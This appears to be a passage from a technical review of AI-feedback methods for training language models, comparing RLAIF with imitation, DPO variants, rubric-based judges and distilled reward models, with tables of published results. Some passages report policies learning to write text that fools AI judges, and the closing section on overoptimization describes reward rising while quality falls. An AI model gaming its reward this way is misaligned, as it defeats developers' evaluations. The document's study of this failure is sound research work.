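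Most of these successes involve short summaries and ordinary dialogue, where a reader can often spot the better response without much expertise. A 125-million-parameter model seems much less likely to choose correctly between two long programs or two proofs, because finding the flaw may take as much skill as writing the solution. None of these studies tested a small labeler on such tasks.

A developer can at least catch the worst failures before training. With 400 human-labeled pairs, the margin of error on labeler agreement is about five points, small enough to distinguish a labeler with 36% or 63% agreement from one that is guessing. The developer can also check whether the labeler's choice changes when the two responses are swapped. This test needs no human labels and would have exposed PaLM 2 XS's position bias.

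## How much of the gain comes from a stronger teacher?

In most experiments, the AI labeler has been much stronger than the policy, though it can be weaker. A stronger model can also help more directly, by writing responses for the policy to imitate through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found that this imitation worked at least as well as RLAIF, and that AI feedback added little afterward. Newer studies have overturned part of that conclusion, showing that preference training can still improve a policy after strong SFT, even when further imitation makes it worse.

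### Teacher and critic

The teacher writes the responses that a policy imitates in SFT, and the critic labels which responses are better. In many open projects of 2023, the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the critic was GPT-4. A policy that improved after training on GPT-4's labels may have benefited from preference training itself, from learning from a stronger model than its teacher, or both. Comparing the policy before and after preference training can't separate these explanations.

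Separating the effect of a stronger teacher from the effect of preference training requires a policy that is trained to imitate GPT-4's responses and gets no preference training. If this policy does as well as the RLAIF policy, GPT-4's preference labels were only one way of passing on its abilities, and perhaps not the best one. Another policy, trained first on GPT-4's responses and then on its preference labels, would show whether the labels add anything beyond imitation.

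### Imitating the critic

Sharma and colleagues used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared ChatGPT conversations. The dataset's responses come from GPT-3.5. The researchers also had GPT-4 and an early version of Claude answer the same prompts, which gave them three teachers. They used GPT-4 and Claude as critics. The policies started from several families of pretrained models, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek.

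For RLAIF, each policy first imitated the teacher's responses to 10% of the prompts. In a test with Llama 7B, SFT on all the prompts was hardly better than SFT on 10%. For each of the other prompts, the critic compared one response from the teacher with one from the SFT policy, and the policy then trained on these labels with DPO. Developers more often compare two responses from the SFT policy, but in this study, training on such pairs produced worse policies. The imitation policies had no preference stage and learned from responses to all the prompts.

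The test was AlpacaEval, again with Davinci003's responses as the comparison. The critic also served as the evaluator, with the same prompt. This should have helped RLAIF, which trains the policy to produce responses the critic rates highly.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than ten points for every pretrained model except Llama 7B with GPT-4's labels, which gained much less. But SFT on the critic's own responses worked as well or better for every model. When the critic was also the teacher, RLAIF did little or no better than SFT alone. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B did worse after RLAIF than after SFT on all of Claude's responses.

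The table gives approximate win rates for Mistral 7B. The last entry describes the general pattern across models.

| Teacher | SFT only | SFT, then DPO on GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 57% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | about 77% to 80% | about the same as SFT only |

Only the 71% is a published win rate. In an appendix to the final version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues put the gain from DPO at 14.4 points, which implies about 57% for SFT on GPT-3.5's responses. They also attribute an advantage of roughly 20 points to GPT-4's responses, but don't make clear whether it is over the SFT policy or over one trained with PPO. Depending on the reading, GPT-4's responses raised Mistral 7B's win rate by an estimated 20 to 23 points, while GPT-4's labels raised it by about 14.

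The PPO policies in the same appendix gained at most 3.4 points over SFT. Sharma and colleagues suspect their limited computing budget kept the gains small, so this result is little evidence about well-tuned reinforcement learning.

### Why the labels added so little

Llama 7B's gains from feedback may have been limited because some pretrained models can't gain much from it, or because a weak policy writes responses that aren't worth comparing. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, so that each model trained on pairs containing the other's responses.

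| Policy | Pairs with Llama 7B's responses | Pairs with Mistral 7B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The swap made little difference. Each policy's win rate was 2.6 points higher with Mistral 7B's responses, which could be chance, since each win rate has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points. The two policies differ by more than 20 points whichever data they use. Sharma and colleagues suggest that DPO mainly teaches a model to tell good responses from bad ones, and that the benefit depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

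The swap may have changed less than it seems. If these pairs followed the study's usual design, the other response in each pair came from GPT-3.5 in both datasets. Mistral 7B was also probably well ahead before DPO, so differences in how the models respond to feedback can't explain the whole gap.

The other explanation is about exploration, and Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses one action from a fixed set. There are 100 actions, ranked by their true reward. A strong teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student picks actions around the 40th. The imitation policy learns from 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The RLAIF policy learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, which the true reward labels without error. The researchers fit a reward $r_\phi$ to these labels and calculate the best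 policy directly:

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_s(a)\,e^{\,r_\phi(a)/\beta},\qquad \beta=0.1$$

Here $\pi_s(a)$ is the student's original probability of choosing action $a$. An advantage of 1 in learned reward multiplies an action's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it can make a rare action much more likely. But if the student picks an excellent action only once in ten million tries, that action will probably never appear among the million actions in the dataset, and its learned reward will be a guess. RLAIF improved the student and made its choices more consistent, but imitation still earned a higher average reward. A smaller $\beta$ would move the RLAIF policy further from the original student, but the policy would also exploit errors in the learned reward.

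The outcome depends on the chosen percentiles. Sharma and colleagues point out that RLAIF could win if the student sometimes picked actions above the 80th percentile.

Later evidence suggests that supplying good responses doesn't fully solve the problem. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares DPO with SFT on mathematics, using the same correct solutions from a teacher. DPO matched or beat SFT for most students, but it barely helped Gemma 2 2B, which initially assigned the correct solutions a low probability. A round of SFT before DPO helped such students but changed the scores of three better-prepared students by at most three points.

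The bandit also can't explain why RLAIF added so little with GPT-4 as both teacher and critic, because every pair then contained a response from GPT-4. A mathematical result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offers a better explanation. When DPO begins, the policy is identical to the reference model, and the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

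If the rejected response $y_l$ comes from the policy itself, the second term averages to zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. This leaves the SFT gradient on the preferred response, multiplied by $\beta/2$. Pan and colleagues prove that this stays approximately true for small $\beta$ if the policy keeps generating fresh rejected responses.

GPT-4 probably preferred its own responses to the SFT policy's most of the time. To the extent that it did, DPO in the 2024 experiment began as further imitation of GPT-4. The match with imitation is inexact because the rejected responses stayed fixed as the policy changed, but it still isn't surprising that DPO ended up close to SFT on the same responses.

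### What this means for human labels

The 2024 study trained no policies on human labels, so it can't show whether human or AI labels are better. Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that imitation could replace RLHF. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an excellent one, so their written examples may be worse than the answers they prefer. A language model can easily write a full answer, and labeling may even take more compute because the model has to read both responses.

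The study also used a single round of DPO on pairs collected in advance, and only AI evaluators judged the results.

The objection about teachers still applies to experiments that compare human and AI labels. In the study by Lee and colleagues at Google, PaLM 2 L labeled summaries for a policy that had learned to summarize from Reddit users, but no policy learned to imitate PaLM 2 L's own summaries. The Reddit users were clearly weak teachers, since raters usually preferred the trained policies' summaries to the users' own. A policy that imitated PaLM 2 L might have beaten both the RLAIF and RLHF policies. *AlpacaFarm*'s comparison of human and GPT-4 labels has the same gap, because none of its four policies imitated GPT-4.

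Filling this gap wouldn't change the tied result in the Google study, because both policies had the same weak teacher. But it could change the practical advice, since a developer with access to PaLM 2 L might get a better summarizer with less effort by asking it for summaries instead of labels.

The same-size experiment addresses only part of the objection. PaLM 2 XS was no larger than the policy, but it may still have written better summaries than Reddit users did, so training the policy to imitate those summaries could have worked as well as training on PaLM 2 XS's labels.

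*Constitutional AI* comes closer to having the missing control, because training with AI labels made its policy more harmless than training it to imitate AI-written revisions had. However, different models wrote the revisions and labeled the responses.

### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

If preference training only passes on a stronger model's abilities, it should fail without one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Tülu 3 8B, whose SFT data already included responses from people and from GPT-4o. The original preference-training recipe used GPT-4o to choose among responses from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues instead used responses from two small models, always labelling Qwen 2.5 3B's response as preferred and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as rejected, without a judge.

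DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 3B model scores 57.5, about the same as Tülu before training. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models, which score 45.8 and 34.3, raised Tülu's average to 59.3.

Geng and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the "delta", even when neither is better than its own. They show the effect most clearly with a trivial skill, writing bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading, because it had learned to add headings and the data set no upper limit.

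Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The student has parameters $\theta$ and predicts label 1 for input $x$ with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$. Two teachers supply the labels, and training raises the probability of the better teacher's label $y_c$ relative to the worse teacher's label $y_r$. The update on one example is proportional to

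$$\nabla_\theta\big[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]=(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

The student's own prediction cancels out of the update. For normally distributed inputs, the average update points along the difference between the two teachers' parameter vectors, each scaled to length one. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the first and second teachers' parameters make with the correct ones. The average update moves the student toward the correct parameters in proportion to $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better.

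For example, teachers with $\alpha_c=0.5$ and $\alpha_r=0.3$ classify about 67% and 60% of inputs correctly. Training on the difference between them can improve a student with $\alpha=0.8$, which classifies about 80% correctly. Imitating the better teacher would tend to lower that student's accuracy toward 67%. Training on the difference also moves the student in irrelevant directions, but with many parameters these rarely line up with the student's errors. The student improves as long as training stops before the irrelevant changes build up.

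A quality difference between the paired responses is not always enough to improve the model. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Larger differences generally helped, up to about half a point on a five-point quality scale. But pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. They suspect that when both responses are much better than the policy's own, DPO may lower the probability of good responses along with bad ones.

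Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their best pairs. In 80.5% of them, its label matched the rule that the larger model's response is better. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, close to the 63.4 from the rule. AI feedback therefore worked well on weak responses, but using a strong critic brought no visible benefit over simply preferring the larger model's response.

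### Preference training after strong SFT

Geng and colleagues also compared preference training with imitation. SFT on responses from Qwen 2.5 72B improved Tülu less than DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model did, which is roughly the reverse of the 2024 result. They point out that Tülu had already learned from strong teachers, so it may have had less to gain from imitation.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a sharper contrast in the training of a 7B reasoning model. Each preference pair used a response from Qwen3 32B as the preferred one and a response from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one, again with no judge. The larger Qwen model scores 83.2 on the paper's tests, compared with 70.3 for the policy after SFT. Further SFT on the larger model's responses lowered the policy's average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Most of the gain from DPO was in mathematics, code and reasoning,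 but the score for following precise instructions fell by 4.5 points.

The developers think the Qwen responses were weaker than the data the policy had already learned from. The benefit of DPO also remained after later reinforcement learning, with a final average of 74.1 with DPO and 71.9 without it, though each figure comes from a single run.

Pan and colleagues found imitation much more effective than Geng and colleagues did, though both started from the same Tülu model. A reward model ranked several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. SFT on the best responses raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark, from 12.7% to 35.8%. DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses reached 36.5%.

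The table lists these comparisons and one more, in which Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback after removing the responses from stronger models. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Policy at the start | Start | SFT on preferred responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| *Olmo 3* | Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
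| Pan and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 12.7 | 35.8 | 36.5 |

The choice of benchmark may explain part of the disagreement. AlpacaEval 2 measures how highly an AI judge rates a policy's answers, and a policy can earn much of its score by copying good answers. On other tests, the same DPO policy was further ahead of the SFT policy, with 64.8 against 61.6 on general knowledge and 62.2 against 57.1 on truthfulness. SFT had slightly lowered the knowledge score from 62.1.

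Pan and colleagues also dispute the importance of the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses. When they kept the preferred responses the same and widened the gap by choosing worse rejected ones, the AlpacaEval score rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. When they used better preferred responses and kept the gap similar, it rose by 7 to 9 points. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, however, once the preferred responses were about as good as the policy's own, improving them further brought little benefit.

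Results on reasoning are mixed about how much a stronger teacher matters. In *Decomposing the Delta*, a study from Capital One, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron 8B on mathematics problems. SFT made the model worse when the solutions came from a weak 7B model and better when they came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. With DPO, pairs of solutions from the 7B model and a 3B model worked about as well as pairs of right and wrong solutions from DeepSeek-R1. But when stronger models wrote the preferred solutions, the policy improved more on science and code.

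Another test in *Decomposing the Delta* is a reason to be careful with small gains. The policy scored about 71.1 on mathematics before DPO and between 71.9 and 73.0 afterward, however the researchers labeled the pairs, even when they marked the wrong solution as the preferred one. They attribute this to differences in the quality of the reasoning. But the same model wrote both solutions, and there is no obvious reason why the wrong ones would be better reasoned, so some of the gain may have had little to do with the labels.

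### Does the 2024 conclusion still hold?

A study that reports a gain from a strong critic should also test a policy trained to imitate the critic. If a weak teacher wrote the SFT responses, replacing them may well help more than adding preference labels.

Sharma and colleagues went further and attributed the gains of AI feedback "virtually entirely" to the use of weak teachers. That claim is too strong for current training. Preference training improved both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 after extensive SFT, while further imitation made Olmo 3 worse. Compared with the 2024 experiment, the newer ones used policies trained on better SFT data, often paired responses from two outside models instead of a teacher and the policy, and mostly used tests with fixed answers. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most.

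These results are stronger evidence for preference training than for AI judges, because the best-known ones used no judge and chose the preferred response by which model wrote it. That method doesn't work when both responses come from the same policy, as they usually do in reinforcement learning, so someone or something has to compare them. A judge can also add to the gains from this method. The Olmo 3 paper reports that for another version of the model, Olmo 3 Instruct, pairs chosen by an AI judge brought gains beyond those from pairing a strong model with a weak one.

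None of these studies compares human labels, AI labels and training on the AI labeler's own answers, all on the same prompts. Relabeling the HelpSteer3 pairs with a current model would also allow that comparison, if the model answered the prompts itself. If training on its answers worked best, the choice between human and AI labels would matter mainly for what preference training could add afterward.

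## Should the judge score responses directly or be distilled into a reward model?

When Lee and colleagues used the same small judge both ways, direct scoring trained a better summarizer than distilling the judge's labels into a reward model. Later experiments don't show that either method is better in general. A distilled reward model can match or beat direct scoring if it learns from a better judge and developers keep it up to date, and it usually needs far fewer calls to that judge.

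### What each design costs

When the judge is distilled into a reward model, it finishes labeling pairs before reinforcement learning starts. The reward model then scores each new response during training in one pass, without generating any text.

Using the judge's scores directly as the reward requires no labeled pairs or reward model, but the judge has to score every response the policy writes. For summaries, the Google researchers' labeler compared 92,000 pairs in both orders, making about 184,000 judgments. Reinforcement learning then made eight passes over roughly 117,000 posts, producing about 935,000 summaries. Scoring those directly would take about five times as many judgments, although each could be shorter because the judge writes no rationale. A second training run would also need new scores, whereas a reward model can be reused.

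The compute needed per step therefore depends mostly on the judge. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS for their direct reward, the same size as their reward models, so the two probably needed about the same compute per response. A judge that reasons before scoring needs much more. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters on four machines with eight GPUs each, and needed four more machines just to run the judge.

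Comparing responses during training takes even more compute. If the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, scoring them takes eight judge calls, while comparing every pair takes 28. Training with comparisons took Liu and colleagues roughly six times as long on the same hardware.

### Why a reward model goes stale

As the policy changes during training, it writes responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if the summaries in the labeled pairs all retell a post in order, and the policy starts opening each summary with the poster's question, the reward model has to extrapolate to score the new style.

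Lee and colleagues call this problem staleness. Developers can fix it by repeatedly labeling responses from the latest policy and training a new reward model. A direct judge doesn't have this problem, because it never learned from one policy's early responses. It can still misjudge unfamiliar text, and a policy can learn to exploit either kind of reward.

### The d-RLAIF score

Lee and colleagues named their direct method d-RLAIF. Their prompt for summaries asks for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect), then gives the post, the summary and the word "SCORE:". The researchers take the judge's probability for each possible score, make the ten probabilities add up to one, and calculate the average:

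$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

Suppose the judge gives a summary of the beach post a 20% probability of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8. The score is

$$6\times0.2+7\times0.5+8\times0.3=7.1$$

The researchers then rescale the score to between $-1$ and $1$. If the rescaling is linear, the reward is $2(7.1-1)/9-1$, or about 0.36.

Averaging preserves small differences between summaries. If the judge gave another summary a 30% probability of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 20% of an 8, that summary's score would be 6.9 and its reward about 0.31. A judge that reported only its most likely score would give both summaries a 7, and the policy would learn nothing from the difference.

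### Direct scoring against distillation

Lee and colleagues compared d-RLAIF with their same-size RLAIF policy on summarization. PaLM 2 XS was the judge for both, and human raters evaluated the summaries.

| Comparison | Win rate | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward vs. SFT | 74% | 65% |
| Distilled reward vs. SFT | 68% | 59% |
| Direct reward vs. distilled reward | 60% | 56% |

The direct policy's 60% win rate in the head-to-head comparison is significantly different from an even split. Length explains some of the advantage but probably not all of it. After adjusting for length, the win rate is 56%, which is also just outside the margin of error if the comparison used about 500 independent judgments. With the same adjustment, the direct policy leads SFT by about 108 Elo points and the distilled policy leads it by about 63.

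The direct policy's 74% win rate against SFT is slightly higher than the 71% for the policy trained on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L and the 73% for the one trained on human labels. Raters didn't compare the direct policy with either of these, so this is only weak evidence that a small judge can do as well when its scores train the policy directly, without a reward model.

On helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint that the policy started from, and raters preferred the trained policy to that checkpoint 66% of the time. This is self-improvement in a strict sense, but the checkpoint had already been trained to follow instructions, so it had presumably learned a good deal about helpful answers that its own answers didn't consistently reflect. The researchers didn't distill the same judge for this task, so we can't tell from this result which design is better.

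### Is the advantage really from skipping the reward model?

The two summarization policies also differed in the judge's task. PaLM 2 XS rated one summary at a time for the direct reward but compared two for the distilled reward. It has a strong position bias, which can't affect the rating of a single summary. Direct scoring may therefore have won by avoiding that bias, with staleness playing little part.

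Lee and colleagues don't report an experiment that tests this. They could have had PaLM 2 XS score each summary in the labeled pairs separately, then trained a reward model on the results. If a policy trained with that reward model had been equally good, the form of the question would explain the gain.

Other evidence suggests that the form of the question does matter. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that AI scores agreed with people more consistently than AI choices between two responses did. Its training method, which uses such scores, also did better than one using AI choices made during training. But the two methods also used different training algorithms, so the second result is weaker evidence than the first.

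### Comparing fresh responses during training

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* tested using a judge directly, without a reward model, but the judge still compares pairs. In this method, called online DPO, the policy writes two responses to a prompt at each step, PaLM 2 L picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair with DPO. The offline version trained on the original, fixed set of human-labeled pairs.

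Human raters saw summaries from four policies and picked the best. Online DPO won 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, with no single winner in the remaining 26%. In a separate comparison with offline DPO alone, online DPO won 63.7% and lost 7.7%. Those percentages match 58 wins and 7 losses in 91 comparisons, so the sample was probably small, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. Online DPO also wrote much longer summaries, but it still had the highest average quality when the researchers grouped summaries by length.

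This is a far bigger win than anything in the original Google study, but the policies differ in both training algorithm and feedback source. To separate the two, the researchers also ran online DPO with the RLAIF reward model choosing between the new responses. The resulting policy beat RLAIF, so some of the gain came from the algorithm. But it won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained by the direct judge, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro.

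That last comparison is good evidence for a direct judge, because both policies used the same algorithm and got feedback on fresh responses. The researchers attribute the gap to staleness, but the reward model may have been a worse judge from the start. Their procedure followed the Google study, which built its reward models on PaLM 2 XS, so a small model probably stood in for PaLM 2 L. Comparing the policies early in training would help distinguish these explanations, since staleness should make the gap grow.

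The advantage also depended heavily on which model was the judge. The table gives online DPO's win rates on summaries, as evaluated by Gemini Pro. The policy was always PaLM 2 XS, and RLAIF used labels from PaLM 2 L.

| Direct judge | vs. SFT | vs. offline DPO | vs. RLAIF | vs. RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

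Online DPO lost to RLAIF when it used the smallest judge, PaLM 2 XS, so a weak direct judge can be worse than a strong judge's distilled labels. In the d-RLAIF experiment, the same small judge did at least as well as a large judge distilled into a reward model. The difference fits the position-bias explanation, because PaLM 2 XS compared pairs of summaries for online DPO but scored single summaries for d-RLAIF. However, the algorithms and evaluators also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position bias.

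A direct reward is also easier to change. When the researchers asked the judge to favor "helpful and short" dialogue responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and asking for "very short" ones cut it to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, but stayed above the SFT model's 3.19. With a distilled reward, the developer would have had to relabel the data and train a new reward model for each version.

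### Giving the judge a rubric

A judge asked only for a score from 1 to 10 has to supply its own criteria for a good answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead gave the judge a list of criteria for each prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and training favored those that scored above the group's average.

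One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis. In the reference answer, the calculated total is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven items, including the right formula, the safe starting dose and a warning about overcorrection.

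In the "explicit" version of the method, the judge checks each item separately. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response satisfies item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding known pitfalls. For the bicarbonate question, the weights add up to 5.3. A dangerous answer that recommended all 780 milliequivalents at once would fail the items on dose, partial correction and overcorrection. If the judge passed it on the other four, it would still earn a reward of $2.7/5.3$, or 0.51, about half the maximum.

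In the "implicit" version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, so it can set the size of the penalty for a dangerous answer. This version did best overall and needs only one judgment per response, whereas checking rubric items separately takes about 7.5 on average.

The table shows results for the implicit version and several alternatives. The policies were trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training.

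| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge, plain 1 to 10 score | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with an AI rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge with an AI rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer raised the score by 8 points over a plain judge. In a similar run, rubrics that GPT-4o-mini wrote for itself gave a score of 32.7%. Deciding in advance what an answer should contain seems to help even when the same model writes the rubric and judges the answer.

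A reference answer alone helped almost as much as a rubric. A developer who already has good reference answers would gain about 4 points by turning them into rubrics, which is useful but much less than the gain over a plain judge. HealthBench also favors rubrics, because it grades answers against a list of criteria. In the study's main experiments, the relative gain from rubrics over the plain judge was up to 31% on HealthBench but only 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

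Rubrics helped the weakest judge most. When Qwen 7B was the judge, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. The scores were 25.0% and 24.9% with the 14B version, and 27.9% and 25.3% with GPT-4o-mini. The gains don't fall steadily across the three judges, but a small model probably finds it easier to check stated criteria than to come up with its own.

Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being correct and concise. Two newer studies also found that better rubrics train better policies. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that every rubric method it tested improved three small policies, and that its own method, designed to produce better rubrics, led in 13 of 15 comparisons. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that the training reward rose by up to 160% with its rubrics,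 compared with 10% to 20% with simpler ones. That rise is weak evidence of quality, but the policies also improved on two separate benchmarks.

### Rubrics against scalar reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared judges with and without checklists and ordinary reward models on the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each scored pairs of the policy's own responses, and the policy then trained with DPO on the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In the checklist version, small programs also checked items such as required keywords.

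FollowBench and InFoBench measure whether a response meets detailed requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure general helpfulness, as judged by AI.

| Source of labels | FollowBench, all requirements met | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Plain judge | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
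| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |

The title overstates the results. Checklists were clearly best for following detailed instructions, but Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and well ahead on AlpacaEval. On RewardBench's safety questions, the better response received the higher checklist score only 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork's scores.

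The plain judge made the policy slightly worse on all four tests, and one example suggests why. When a user asked for a Spanish translation, the plain judge gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct answer and to one full of garbled text in several languages. With a checklist, the same judge gave them about 95 and 0.

Neither reward model learned from the 72B judge, so the experiment doesn't test distillation. It does show that careful judging can be slow. The judge gave 25 scores for each checklist item, which took about four days on eight GPUs, while training the policy took about three hours. Using five scores per item cut the time by more than half and kept most of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

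### Training a small judge

Developers can also distill a strong judge into a smaller one that still applies a rubric. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion from the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B. They used the probe as the reward for a policy answering science questions and compared it with an untrained Qwen3-8B judge.

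The probe raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while the larger judge raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge. The 1.7B model's agreement with GPT-4o, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts and 0.835 with the probe. A small distilled judge can therefore be faster and better than a larger prompted one, at least when the criteria are explicit.

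Liu and colleagues compared two ways of training small judges on scores from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. One group learned to predict the score immediately, and the other learned to reproduce the large model's reasoning first. Both kinds agreed closely with the large model on a fixed test set. But the large model's scores kept rising only for policies trained with the reasoning judges, largely because those policies learned to write text that fools AI judges.

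In this study, rubrics improved the judge much less than training did. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a rubric raised an untrained 14B judge's score from 41.7 to 60.9, but a trained judge's score only from 87.8 to 89.7. The trained judge still eventually failed as a reward, with or without the rubric.

### Keeping a distilled reward fresh

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of refreshing. It trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert with limited time. Ye and Benton measured success by that model's scores, so training directly on them set the upper limit.

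They then tried to get the same improvement with fewer expert judgments by using a copy of the weaker model for routine judging. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved.

| Reward | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores every response | 100% | 100% |
| Weaker model, plain prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker model, rubric updated during training | up to 35% | about 35% |
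| Weaker model, retrained on expert feedback during training | 80% to 100% | 100% |

Retraining the judge every few hundred steps matched the expert's direct scores while using a third as many expert judgments for stories and a tenth as many for experiment plans. With a twentieth as many, it still reached about 80% on stories. A judge that learned only from the expert's scores became unreliable sooner than one that also learned from the expert's written explanations.

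A prompted judge can also become less reliable as the policy changes. After 350 steps of training on stories, the judge's scores generally matched the expert's less well than at the start, even after Ye and Benton had updated its prompt with new feedback, because the policy had moved toward stories the judge was bad at rating.

### When each reward makes sense

Direct scoring is the obvious choice when a good judge is cheap enough to call on every response, or when the developer expects to change the instructions often. If the only good judge is too expensive to call that often, these results favor distilling it into a reward model and refreshing that model over calling a weaker judge directly.

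A rubric is most useful when people can state what a good answer must contain, as in medical questions or tasks with detailed instructions, and when the judge has had no special training. For general conversation and safety, a well-trained scalar reward model is often at least as good and uses much less compute. A judge that reasons may be worth the extra compute on harder tasks, but the evidence for this comes from AI evaluators that the policies trained with such a judge learned to fool.

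Only the two Google studies had people rate the trained policies, and both used PaLM 2, which is far behind current models. A useful next experiment would train four policies using the same current judge. The judge would score responses directly for the first, score them with a rubric for the second, and be distilled into a reward model for the other two, with the reward model refreshed for only one of them. People would then compare the four policies.

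## What happens when training against each reward continues for long?

If training continues long enough, a policy often stops improving or gets worse while its measured reward keeps rising. Researchers have seen this with reward models trained on human or AI labels, and with judges that score responses directly. No experiment has shown that AI-labeled rewards fail sooner than human-labeled ones. The two seem to fail differently, because each policy exaggerates whatever its labelers overrated.

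### How quality falls while the reward rises

A reward model is most reliable on responses like the labeled ones. It usually gives far too high a score to some of the other responses a policy could write. At first the policy almost never writes these, so they do little damage. But each time it does, the high score makes similar responses more likely, and with enough training they become common.

Suppose the policy writes three kinds of summary of the post about the beach date. Plain summaries have a true quality of 0, good ones 1, and ones that invent drama −1. The labeled pairs contained almost no invented drama, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2. It scores the other two kinds correctly. The best policy under the usual penalty multiplies each kind's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a larger $1/\beta$ means stronger optimization.

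| $1/\beta$ | Plain | Good | Dramatic | Average reward | Average quality |
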